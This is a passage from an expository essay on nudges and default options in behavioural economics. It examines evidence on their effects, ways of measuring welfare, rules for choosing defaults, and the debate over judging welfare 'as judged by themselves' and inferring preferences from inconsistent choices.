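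Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, read the earlier evidence more favourably, concluding that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out laws, though they regard the default as one factor among many. The recent Dutch figures fit a modest effect on families. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that families agreed to donation in 60 percent of cases in 2021 and 56 percent in 2025, compared with a peak of 48 percent under the old law. In England, about 37 percent of the potential donors whose status hospitals knew in 2025 had registered a wish to donate and 3 percent a refusal. The law presumes that the roughly 60 percent who had registered neither consented, but this gives a grieving family little evidence of what the person wanted.

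### The average nudge

Pension and donation defaults are two of the most studied nudges, and most others are milder. To estimate how well nudges work in general, researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis. Mertens and colleagues published the best-known one in January 2022. It covered 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, meaning that the average nudge moved behaviour by 43 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), most studies of nudging reported a positive effect, often a statistically significant one.

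That record could arise even if many nudges did nothing. With n people in each of two groups, an estimate of d has to reach about 1.96 × √(2/n) to be statistically significant by the conventional test. The threshold is 0.28 for 100 people in each group and 0.09 for 1,000. If researchers run many small trials of a useless letter and journals publish only the significant successes, every published trial with 100 people per group will show an effect of at least 0.28. This publication bias makes small published studies show larger effects than big ones, and statisticians can use that pattern to estimate what the average would be if every trial had been published.

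Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied such a correction to the same data and found no remaining evidence that nudges change behaviour. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* quotes their caveat that effects varied within every area except finance, "which implies that some nudges might be effective". Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to reduce climate change by altering people's behaviour without paying them and, after adjusting for publication bias, likewise found no evidence that these work.

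Others doubt that the average means much, whether it is 0.43 or, after correction, zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods in behavioural science, objected to combining such different interventions in one number, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation was an important issue. A planner deciding whether to send a reminder about flu vaccination learns little from an average that includes pension defaults and cafeteria layouts. Results for particular markets can be clearer. In *Judging Nudging*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues collected more than 300 estimates for cigarettes, flu vaccination and household energy, and found that nudges changed behaviour in all three.

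A better way to avoid publication bias is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. In a comparison set of trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the planner wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, an increase of a third. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, or 8 percent. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, which distorts results more when trials are small, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as their subject and how they were meant to work.

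The 1.4-percentage-point effect is probably the best guide to what a government can expect from a letter or a redesigned form. It is definitely above zero, though a corrected average of small academic trials could easily fail to detect it. If an agency writes to a million people, 14,000 more of them will act, at little expense. Some writers take effects of this size as a reason to prefer mandates. But the comparison between the two samples leaves out nudges that change a default, which have larger immediate effects. The 1.4 points are therefore a poor guide to the first-year effect of automatic enrolment, which is itself a poor guide to the pension people end up with.

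### Measuring the gain

Suppose the letter prompts 14,000 people to act. Whether they gain depends on whether they were making a mistake before. Economists often assume that they were. If a warning label cuts sales of a $2 drink as much as a 10 percent price rise would, the usual inference is that buyers had been overvaluing the drink by 20 cents and that the label made them better off by correcting this. This calculation assumes that buyers were making a mistake, which a critic of paternalism disputes. It would show the same gain if the label worked by making people ashamed of a drink they had good reason to enjoy.

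One way to avoid the assumption is to ask people who receive a nudge what it is worth to them. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this with home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The sample was 19,929 households, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. Everyone first received some introductory reports, so that they knew what the reports were like. Then, according to an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Kessler used a list of prices to find out how much each household would pay to keep receiving them. In a list of this kind, people choose repeatedly between the reports with one sum of money and a different sum without them. One of their choices takes effect, so they do best by answering honestly.

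When households say what they would pay for home energy reports, their answers reflect drawbacks that a meter can't measure. Behavioral Scientist, an online magazine, cites living in a dimly lit house and feeling shame at using more than the neighbours. Suppose that a year of reports cuts a household's bill by $20, prevents $4 worth of pollution damage and costs $6 to send. A conventional evaluation would put the gain at $20 + $4 − $6 = $18. But if the household, having weighed the savings against the bother, would pay only $5 for the reports, the gain is $5 + $4 − $6 = $3.

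In Allcott and Kessler's sample, the reports increased welfare, but by much less than conventional methods suggested. They write in the working-paper version that those methods overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7, and in both versions they estimate that the overstatement for such reports as a whole might come to $620 million. The gain would double if the sender chose which households got the reports by predicting who would benefit. Targeting could help this much only if the reports were worth much more to some households than to others.

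Willingness to pay comes closer than energy savings to Thaler and Sunstein's test, because it reflects the judgment of people who have already experienced the nudge. But it also reflects their errors. A household that undervalues next winter's savings, which may be why it wasted energy in the first place, will undervalue the report too. The mug experiment raises another difficulty, because a household might demand more to give up a report it regards as its own than it would pay to get one. And a poor family may offer little for something that helps it a lot. Willingness to pay is useful mainly for discovering costs that the planner overlooked.

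Even a nudge that corrects the average mistake can do harm, if it has its effect on the wrong people. Imagine two people who buy sugary drinks. Dora overvalues a can by $1 and Ben doesn't overvalue it at all. Each of them would buy one can fewer a week for every extra dollar on the price, so Dora buys one can too many. She loses about 50 cents a week by it, because the first sips of overconsumption are nearly worth their price and the last are worth a dollar less. Now compare two labels:

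- Dora heeds the first label and Ben ignores it. She gives up the extra can, and neither of them is making a mistake any longer.
- Ben heeds the second label and Dora ignores it. He gives up a can he was right to enjoy, she goes on buying one too many, and the loss rises from 50 cents to $1.

Both labels reduce sales by one can a week, so they would look equally effective in a trial that recorded only sales. The second label also cuts the average mistake from 50 cents to zero, because Ben's new undervaluation cancels Dora's overvaluation. In this simple case, the average loss per person is half the sum of the squared average mistake and the variance of the mistakes, which measures how widely they are spread. The second label removes the first term but quadruples the variance.

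Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that a nudge's average effect on purchases doesn't matter for welfare in two situations. If the government already sets the best possible tax on a product, the tax corrects buyers' average mistake, so a nudge helps only by reducing how much mistakes vary between buyers. The same is true if sellers have a fixed stock and absorb any change in demand by changing their price, because a label can then change who buys the product but not the total amount sold.

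Allcott and colleagues also ran experiments with fuel economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. The labels reduced purchases of inefficient cars and sugary drinks, but the researchers conclude that they may have lowered welfare because they increased the variance of people's mistakes. For example, the buyers most likely to read a health label are probably those who already worry about their health, and some of them may have had little to correct.

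The point applies to pensions too. At the firm with the 5 percent default, average saving after a year was almost what it would have been without the default, but only because the default brought some employees into the plan and led others to save less. Both groups gained if the new savers had been putting off the paperwork and the others would otherwise have saved more than they needed. But the average would be the same if the new savers had high-interest debts and the others had no other savings, in which case the default made both groups worse off.

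## How a planner decides which way to steer

An employer choosing between a 3 percent and a 5 percent default would like to know in advance who will gain and who will lose. Sunstein and Thaler recommend comparing costs and benefits where feasible. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, but that measure fails here because what people would pay depends on the default. Law students who imagined they already had two extra weeks of holiday valued them at more than twice what other students would pay to get them.

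The first number people see can matter just as much. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study in which Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people what they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of death or injury on the road. The researchers showed each person a sum, then moved it up or down until they had found the least and the most the person might pay. For a cut of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, the group that saw £25 first would pay at most £149, while the group that saw £75 first would pay at least £232. Governments often divide such sums by the reduction in risk to put a value on saving a life. In this case the value would be at most £3.7 million or at least £5.8 million, depending on which number people saw first.

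Without prices, the planner has to make an assessment that Sunstein and Thaler call "inevitably somewhat subjective". For automatic enrolment, they weigh the gains to people who would otherwise miss an employer's match against the losses to people who need the money now. They guess that the gains are larger, partly because saving too little for retirement usually does more harm than saving too much, and partly because few people opt out once they realise they have been enrolled.

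That second reason treats choices as evidence of welfare, although Sunstein and Thaler deny that people always choose what is good for them. They reply that some choices are better evidence than others. People choose better after a cooling-off period, with no salesperson present, and workers who realised that their employer had "tricked" them into saving too much might also take the trouble to opt out. This is a fair point, but Thaler and Sunstein also suggest that inertia may be the main reason people stay with defaults. If inertia kept people out of the plan before, it can keep them in it now, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that they are content.

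### Three rules of thumb

A planner often lacks the information for a full comparison or can't justify the expense. Sunstein and Thaler offer three substitutes. The planner can pick what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, require everyone to choose, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of.

Following the majority works when most people would make the same choice whatever the default. An employer can tell without a study that its staff don't want 30 percent of their pay to go into savings. Sunstein and Thaler would have planners follow a clear and suitably informed majority unless the planners have real confidence in a different judgement. But the rule becomes circular when the default determines what the majority chooses. At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, most staff stayed out of the pension plan when they had to sign up, and most stayed in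 when they had to opt out, so an employer looking for the majority's wishes would have reached opposite conclusions under the two defaults.

Requiring everyone to choose avoids that particular circle, but Thaler and Sunstein warn that people's answers may be poorly informed or bad for them. Requiring a choice brings more people into pension plans than an opt-in form does, but fewer than automatic enrolment. They add that if automatic enrolment probably promotes welfare, it may be better than asking. But a planner requires a choice because she doesn't know what is good for people. If she needs to know that before she can decide whether to accept their answers, asking them has not helped her much.

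One rule is to choose the default that the fewest people would change. Sunstein and Thaler imagine that 10 percent of drivers opt out when the law presumes that they want to donate their organs, and that 30 percent opt in when it presumes that they don't. The presumption in favour of donation then seems better, because more people are satisfied enough to leave it alone. But these figures would also fit a population in which 30 of every 100 drivers want to donate, 10 don't, and 60 never return a form. The rule would then follow the wishes of the 40 who act, which is reasonable, but we would learn nothing about what the other 60 want.

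The rule also becomes circular if the default changes what people want, or if the planner controls how hard it is to leave. An employer who adds three pages to the opt-out form will see fewer opt-outs and, by this rule, will seem to have found a better default. To avoid this, a planner should compare only defaults that are equally easy to leave. Sunstein thinks people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, and a planner who agrees should not discourage them.

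### When counting opt-outs works

Economists have since worked out when the rule about opt-outs gives good results. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) start from employees who each have an ideal contribution rate, the one they would pick if they chose actively. Suppose everyone would pay $60 to avoid the trouble of opting out, and an employee's loss from staying at the default is proportional to the square of its distance from her ideal rate. If she weighs this loss correctly, she stays when it is under $60 and opts out when it is over.

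The losses of those who stay therefore range from nothing to $60. If their ideal rates are spread evenly around the default, the average loss is a third of the maximum, or $20, because the average squared distance from the default is a third of the largest. Those who stay avoid $60 of trouble and lose $20 on average, for an average gain of $40, so the planner should want as many people as possible to stay.

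If employees count only a fraction β of their loss when they decide, perhaps because of present bias, they stay until the loss reaches $60/β, and the average loss among those who stay is $60/(3β). At β = 0.5 the average loss is $40, so those who stay are on average $20 better off than if they had filled in the form. At β = 0.25 it is $80, and they are on average $20 worse off. When β is below 1/3, staying leaves people worse off on average, and the planner should choose a default so unattractive that as many people as possible leave it and choose for themselves, which is the opposite of what Thaler and Sunstein advise.

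This reasoning is exact only when opting out is very little trouble, but simulations by Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest that it is a decent guide more widely. A version of the rule that weights employees differently achieved at least three quarters of the attainable gain, and often nearly all of it, even when 60 percent of people kept the default. An unweighted count of opt-outs usually did about as well. Both did worst when ideal rates clustered around two values, such as 2 and 3 percent. The default that the fewest people left then fell between the clusters, at a rate that both groups would tolerate but few people wanted.

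Most of these results assume that the planner accepts each employee's ideal rate as what is best for that employee. The rule therefore corrects for inertia and treats people's active choices as needing no correction. If the planner thinks that employees aim too low, the best default will tend to be above their most common choice, but Bernheim and Mueller Gastell can't say how far above without an estimate of how large the employees' mistake is. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, conclude that almost any contribution rate may be the best default, depending on which theory the planner uses to explain why people stay at a default and which view of welfare the planner adopts. They find reasonably robust arguments only for the highest rate that the employer matches and for zero. For the woman on $40,000 whose employer matches her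 contributions up to 6 percent, those defaults are 6 percent and zero.

### Asymmetric paternalism

In the same year that Sunstein and Thaler published their papers, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test that counts the people who err separately from those who don't. They call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make errors and does little or no harm to people who choose well. On their test a policy is worth having if

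p·B − (1 − p)·C − I + ΔΠ > 0.

Here p is the share of people who err, B is the average gain to each of them, C is the average cost to everybody else, I is the cost of putting the policy into effect, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits. All the amounts are per person.

Suppose a cooling-off period saves $500 for each buyer who was about to make a mistake, costs every other buyer $50 in delay, costs $10 a buyer to run, and leaves profits unchanged. If p is the share of buyers who were about to make a mistake, the average gain per buyer is 500p − 50(1 − p) − 10, which is positive when p is greater than 60/550, or about 11 percent. So the policy is worthwhile even if eight buyers in nine were not about to make a mistake. If sellers also lost $40 of profit per buyer, the break-even share would rise to about 18 percent.

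This is a different standard from libertarian paternalism, as Sunstein and Thaler recognise. A ban could pass the test if almost nobody who was thinking clearly wanted the product, while a default that people are free to leave could fail it if many people with good reasons to leave overlooked the form. Under the test, a planner considers how large the burden is on people who choose well, which is a better guide than whether an option technically remains open. Defaults and waiting periods appeal to people who disagree about how often consumers err because, when C is small, a small share of errors is enough to justify the policy.

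But the planner has to know which choices are errors before she can estimate p or B. Suppose she counts 20 percent of buyers as mistaken, so the cooling-off period seems worth 100 − 40 − 10 = $50 a buyer. If half of those buyers really wanted an expensive vacuum cleaner, p is only 10 percent and the policy loses $5 a buyer (50 − 45 − 10). Similarly, an employee who reads her contract and stays at 3 percent because she loves to travel counts toward p if the planner thinks she undervalues her old age, but not if the planner thinks she knows what she wants. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, which applies this kind of analysis to medical decisions, concludes that a planner needs extensive knowledge to find the best paternalistic policy, and rarely has it.

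### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This seems to solve this problem by letting people say which of their own choices are errors. In *Misbehaving* (2015), Thaler insisted that he and Sunstein only want to reduce "what people would themselves call errors". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the test.

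On one reading, people acknowledge the error themselves. Thaler tells of a dinner party at which his guests were eating so many cashews that they would have had no appetite for the meal. He took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. This was a nudge because the guests could still have gone to the kitchen for more. Their thanks expressed their own judgement, so nobody had to reconstruct it.

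On the other reading, the judgement is the one the person would make if fully informed and free of error. This reading covers far more cases, including many that don't involve temptation. Thaler and Sunstein mention someone who eats a high-fat diet for years with no warning signs until a heart attack. Sugden calls this man Bill and points out that all along Bill thought he was eating sensibly. Experts may say that Bill reasoned badly from the evidence, but they can't say that he judged his diet to be a mistake before his heart attack.

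Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein use the hypothetical reading when they cite obesity rates, because they infer from the harm of obesity that people must have made an error, without identifying one. The planner's own view of what is good for people then enters the argument, even though the test seemed to exclude it. Sugden doesn't claim that this makes the policies wrong, but he thinks their supporters should admit that the policies are paternalistic and defend them as such.

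### Jane and the cream cake

Sugden imagines Jane, a customer at Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria, to show how rarely the acknowledged reading might apply. She is in good health but seriously overweight, she knows what dieticians advise, and she usually chooses cream cake over fruit. A questionnaire asks her which of eight statements best explains why. The table paraphrases the statements and lists the psychological tendencies that Sugden thinks each might reflect.

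| Jane's explanation | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|
| I always resolve not to have cake, but can't resist when I see it | Failure of self-control |
| I love rich food, and living to a great age doesn't appeal to me | A real taste, and perhaps difficulty imagining the pleasures of old age |
| I'll eat better when I'm a few years older | Procrastination, or a mistaken idea of her future self |
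| Most people I know eat as much fat and sugar as I do | Copying others, and a convenient choice of whom to copy |
| My grandparents were thin and died young | Too much weight on personal experience |
| My grandparents were fat and lived long | The same |
| Experts keep changing their advice | Adjusting beliefs to fit what she likes |
| I put on weight whatever I eat | Self-deception about how much she eats |

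Jane admits to choosing against her own judgement only if she says that she made a resolution and failed to keep it. In every other explanation, she maintains that she knows what she is doing and that the experts' advice doesn't fit her. Sugden guesses that most people would rather not explain their behaviour as error, so the admission would be less common than the other replies. Even a person who breaks resolutions may not see this as weakness. Jane might say that she has resolved not to eat cake very often, but has it when she is in the mood because she doesn't believe in being obsessive. If she says so calmly, away from the counter, a planner can't claim that eating cake goes against her own judgement.

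Nobody has answered this questionnaire, so it shows which replies are possible, not how common each would be. Sugden's two readings leave out a useful middle case, in which the planner counts errors that people would concede once they had seen the relevant facts. Some of Jane's explanations depend on facts. If she kept a food diary for a month and found that she ate far more than she thought, she might well agree that she had been mistaken. Bill might have agreed too, if a doctor had shown him his cholesterol results. Such a planner goes beyond what people say now, but relies much less on her own judgement than one who imagines Jane with unlimited cognitive ability. People would probably stand by the replies about enjoying rich food and not wanting to be obsessive, whatever facts they saw.

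### Sunstein's three categories

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the test is meant to limit what planners may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler openly defend a mild form of it. He compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is supposed to know the way better than the driver but lets the driver set the destination. He then divides nudges into three categories.

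In the first category, people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. The second category is self-control problems that people recognise in themselves. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, can't bear the graphic pictures on new cigarette packets, and quits. Sunstein thinks both categories are large.

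The third category contains people who had no settled preference beforehand, or whose preference the nudge altered. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she is happy to stay in it. She would have been just as happy with an expensive plan with fuller cover if the employer had enrolled her in that instead. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches, knows they are high in calories and has no bias. Her employer rearranges the cafeteria so that salad and fruit are the easiest things to reach, and she starts to eat them and enjoys them just as much.

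Sunstein concedes that the test gives no unique answer for Mary, and that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". The planner would have to study people's welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively. The second method is a refined version of following the majority, and it becomes circular again if informed people's choices also shift with the way the options are presented. Sunstein maintains that the test still restricts planners, because it would rule out the new cafeteria if Gretchen disliked the salad. But the restriction is loose. If Gretchen had started out happily eating salad, and her employer had won her over to burgers by moving them to the front, that change would also have passed. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

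He answers the question in Sugden's title with polls from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Australia, in which strong majorities approved of nudges towards healthy lifestyles. To test the guess that few people admit to weak self-control, he also asked about 200 people online whether they agreed that they had a self-control problem, such as eating, smoking or drinking too much or saving too little. Seventy percent agreed (55 percent somewhat and 15 percent strongly), 22 percent disagreed and 8 percent were neutral.

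### Sugden's rejoinder

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, accepts that the test works for people like Luke and for anyone who acknowledges a problem of self-control. He mainly objects to the idea that people are reliably satisfied after a nudge. One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who can't decide about an operation and will follow his doctor's advice, whatever it is. The doctor stresses what Thomas would lose without the operation, and he agrees to have it. Sugden points out that if Thomas reads a medical website that dwells on the risks shortly before the operation, he may wish he had refused. A nudge changes the context in which somebody judges, and another change of context may reverse the judgement.

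Asking people afterwards whether they are glad doesn't settle whether a planner steered them well unless they would give the same answer in other contexts. Mary's employer could partly check this by showing her both insurance plans side by side a year later and asking which she prefers. If she still preferred the plan she had, that would be better evidence than her failure to switch, though she might prefer it only because she had grown used to it.

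Sugden also doubts the survey. Its question covered any self-control issue, large or small, in any part of life, and almost anybody might admit to one. The survey also began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which is the kind of nudge Sunstein recommends for persuading students to drink less. Sugden suggests that a better test is how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" that locked them out of their accounts for a fixed period, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

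That is roughly one user in 900 each week, or less than 6 percent of users over a year even if nobody pressed the button twice. But this figure probably understates the problem, since people who can't stop gambling may not manage to press a button that stops them, and many of the 2.7 million may hardly gamble at all. Other evidence supports Sunstein. At the first firm to offer Save More Tomorrow, 78 percent of the employees who received the offer committed in advance to higher contributions. Some may simply have trusted the advice, but this suggests that many people want help saving. There is no comparable figure showing that most people who eat cake want help avoiding it.

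The polls are consistent with both views. Sugden grants that health nudges have wide political support, but people may think that a nudge is good for others and accept it for themselves as a minor drawback. Sunstein cites a study by Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers as evidence that people would like to be nudged themselves. According to Sugden, it found only that approval was the same whether the description of a nudge referred to "people" or to "you", and James Cornwell and David Krantz reported conflicting results. Majority approval gives a government good reason to think that it may put fruit at the front, but it doesn't show that Jane wants the fruit there.

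Sunstein's example of a navigation device doesn't help with Jane either. A driver asks for directions and names the destination, but a cafeteria customer does neither. Sugden adds that if any expert whom people choose to consult, even a gardener, counts as a paternalist, the word is no longer useful.

Sugden seems to be right on the central point. "As judged by themselves" has a clear meaning only where people's judgements hold up in different contexts, and a planner can't use it to decide which way to steer Mary, Gretchen or Thomas. But Sunstein's first two categories cover a good deal, including most reminders and probably much of pension policy, and in those cases a planner can act without deciding what is good for anyone.

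Acknowledged errors can also justify more nudges than Sugden's guess about their rarity suggests, because one nudge usually reaches everybody at once. With the figures used above, a cooling-off period is worthwhile if 11 percent of people err. A cafeteria director could therefore count as mistaken only the customers who say they want help resisting the cake, treat everyone else as choosing well, and still find it worthwhile to move the cake to the back. This would not make Jane better off as judged by herself. She would walk a few steps further for her cake so that other customers could keep their resolutions, and the director would have to justify the move to her on that basis.

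## Methods for inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

A cafeteria director can ask customers whether they want help resisting the cake, but few planners can question everybody they affect. Employers and governments mostly have records of what people chose. Economists have developed ways to infer preferences from such records even when the choices conflict. These methods are less demanding for a planner than imagining an ideal adviser, but each eventually requires a judgement that can't be derived from the records.

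### Verdicts only where choices agree

The most cautious method comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2009), which describes each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options. The ancillary condition, d, is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to what is good for the person, such as the default, the order of the options or the time of choosing. The method counts option x as better than option y for someone if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the other options and the ancillary condition. If they sometimes choose x and sometimes y when both are available, the method doesn't rank the two.

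Suppose the median seller and the median chooser in the mug experiment were the same woman. She wants at least $7.12 to sell a mug she owns, but if she doesn't own one, she would choose the mug only over sums below $3.12. She picks the mug over $2 in both roles, so the mug is better for her than $2. She picks $9 over the mug in both roles, so $9 is better for her than the mug. At $5 she keeps the mug if she owns it and takes the money if she doesn't, so the method can't rank the two. The same is true of every sum between $3.12 and $7.12.

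Bernheim and Rangel prove that the method never ranks options in a circle, even for people whose choices are cyclical. They also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices will settle fewer comparisons. But a method that never overrules choices can't recommend a nudge. A new default changes only the ancillary condition, so whatever people pick under it was also available when they picked something else under the old one, and can't be unambiguously better. The method therefore can't show that automatic enrolment helped or harmed anyone.

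Bernheim and Rangel also extend the standard theorem about competitive markets to customers who choose inconsistently. If every choice counts as evidence, a competitive market leaves no change that would be unambiguously better for everybody. This guarantee is weak because the more people's choices conflict, the fewer changes are unambiguously better for them. When their choices conflict enough, almost any outcome meets this standard.

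Present bias can make the method nearly useless over long periods. Suppose someone values anything she gets after today at 95 percent of what it would be worth to her now, and doesn't otherwise discount the future. If she must choose between $21.50 today and $100 in thirty days, she waits for the $100. Now suppose she can end the wait on any day by taking a cash sum, which starts at $21.50 and rises by about 5 percent a day. On the last day before the $100 arrives, she would take just over $95 rather than wait until tomorrow. The day before that, knowing what she will do, she would take just over $90. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so she takes the $21.50 at once. She has now chosen each sum over the other, so the method can't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

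### Throwing out suspect choices

To reach more verdicts, a planner has to exclude some choices from the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because their attention, memory or forecasting failed. They define a mistake as a choice that was made under such a misunderstanding and conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Their behaviour when they notice the traffic is better evidence of what they want.

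Planners can look for suspect situations by testing what people know, asking whether they overlooked something, or using brain research. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when users encounter cues associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices that addicts make away from those cues.

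The planner could settle the question of the mug by excluding some of the woman's choices, but the answer depends on which ones. If the planner excludes her choices as an owner, $5 is better for her than the mug, and if the planner excludes her choices as a non-owner, the mug is better. In both roles she understood that she could have either a mug or $5, so Bernheim and Rangel's test gives no reason to exclude either set. A planner might still think that ownership distorts judgement, but that is a view about which of her feelings should count.

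In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), the philosopher Johanna Thoma defends leaving such cases open. She argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method, as Bernheim later interpreted it, can respect people's own view of their interests, because it discards only clear mistakes and allows for some comparisons to have no answer. According to an LSE blog post on the same subject, people's desires for things like health and good taste are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to weigh them. If so, someone who weighs them differently on different days need not have made a mistake on any of those days. This is a reasonable account of the mug, but it does not help a planner choose defaults, since a default matters only to people whose choices change with it.

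The planner also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if the planner made the decision for the person. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which someone picks for herself no longer applies when another person chooses, so it belongs to the ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that economists may draw this line differently. Ownership of the mug is a hard case. If the woman has grown fond of her own mug, giving it up is a different experience from never receiving one, so her choices were consistent.

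Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, an article that first appeared in 2025, argue that economists make these decisions on the basis of values and should say which ones. They formalise three:

- Normative individualism: an option can be better for a person only if there is some situation in which that person would choose it, and it must be better if the person would choose it in every situation.
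- Normative context-independence: what is better for a person doesn't change with the context of the choice.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever a person chooses in a given context is better for them in that context.

Context-independence, consumer sovereignty and normative individualism all lead to the same ranking if a person's choices never change with the context, so standard economics never had to choose between them. The woman with the mug chooses differently depending on whether she owns it, so economists must choose between the values in her case. Under context-independence, she is making a mistake about $5 either as an owner or as a non-owner, and an economist should find out which. Under consumer sovereignty, she is right both times. Normative individualism is compatible with either view, because she would choose the mug in one situation and the money in another.

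Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider normative individualism the most desirable of the three, but note that an economist who defines welfare in advance may violate it. For example, a health official violates it by holding that fruit is better for a customer who would choose cake in every possible layout. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, and want economists to focus on explaining what an error is. This diagnosis seems right. Bernheim and Rangel's account of error covers only misunderstanding, and much of behavioural economics concerns people who understand their options.

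### Learning from people whom the default doesn't move

Bernheim and Rangel's method also requires observing the same person in different situations, but company records usually show each new employee's pension decision only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much a planner can learn from such records. It uses data from the company that Madrian and Shea studied, where automatic enrolment raised participation from 49 to 86 percent.

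If people hired before and after the change were alike, and nobody would sign up when they have to but leave when enrolled automatically, then the 49 percent who signed up would also have stayed in an automatic plan, and the 14 percent who opted out of the automatic plan wouldn't have signed up for the other one. These two groups are the 63 percent of staff who would choose the same way under either default, whom Goldin and Reck call consistent. If consistent employees choose what they prefer, the share of them who prefer to join is 49/(49 + 14), or about 78 percent.

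The calculation also assumes that the default doesn't change which option is better for an employee. Goldin and Reck think this is plausible for pensions, since there is little reason for anyone's need to save to depend on how an employer designs its forms. The assumption that nobody acts against the default matters more. Without it, all 14 percent who opted out might have signed up if the default had been not to join. They would then account for 14 of the 49 percent who signed up, leaving 35 percent who join under both defaults, so the records would show only that at least 35 percent of staff prefer to join. Goldin and Reck can't rule this out directly, but participation was higher with automatic enrolment in every group of employees they examined, as one would expect if people rarely act against the default.

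The other 37 percent of employees do whatever the default is. The share of all staff who want to join is 49 percent if none of these employees want to, and 86 percent if all of them do. Changing the default affects only these employees' participation, so the calculation doesn't identify the preferences that would be most useful to know.

The 78 percent figure applies to everyone if people's preferences are unrelated to whether the default sways them. That could be true if some people are more passive than others in general, not just about pensions. It is less likely if people override a default only when they have enough to gain. Suppose employees who want to join would gain a lot from the employer's match, and those who don't would lose little by being enrolled. Those who want to join will then take the trouble to sign up, while those who don't will often stay wherever the employer puts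 them. As a result, the share of people who would rather not join will be larger among those who follow the default than among those who don't.

Goldin and Reck find some evidence that, in groups of employees where more people choose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers prefer to join the retirement plan. The table gives their estimates under different assumptions.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all staff who prefer to join |
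|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49 to 86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have too little at stake to change it | 56% | 69% |

Under each of the last three assumptions, most of the people whom automatic enrolment affects want to be enrolled, but between 22 and 44 percent would rather have stayed out.

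A planner can learn more about people whose choices depend on the default by making the decision easier and seeing who begins to choose consistently. Goldin and Reck imagine a company where 40 percent of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. A change such as clearer controls then moves these figures to 45 and 50 percent. The share who follow the default has fallen from 25 to 5 percent, so 20 percent of customers have become consistent. The share who opt in has risen by only 5 points, so a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data, compared with 53 percent (40 out of 75) of those who were consistent from the start. An employer could try the same with pensions by giving a simpler form to some new staff, chosen at random.

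The method assumes that consistent choices are correct. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who chose consistently preferred not to join the plan. Perhaps they were right, because the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years and many of them would have left by then. Goldin and Reck find that preferences for joining closely track how many employees in a group were still at the firm after two years. But young and poorly paid workers may also be more prone to present bias, and someone who refuses the plan under both defaults because they give too much weight to this month's pay would count as preferring to stay out. The method corrects for the effect of the default but not for other errors. If Jane takes the cream cake wherever the director puts it, she would count as preferring cake, even if her choice is a mistake.

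### Taxing a failure of self-control

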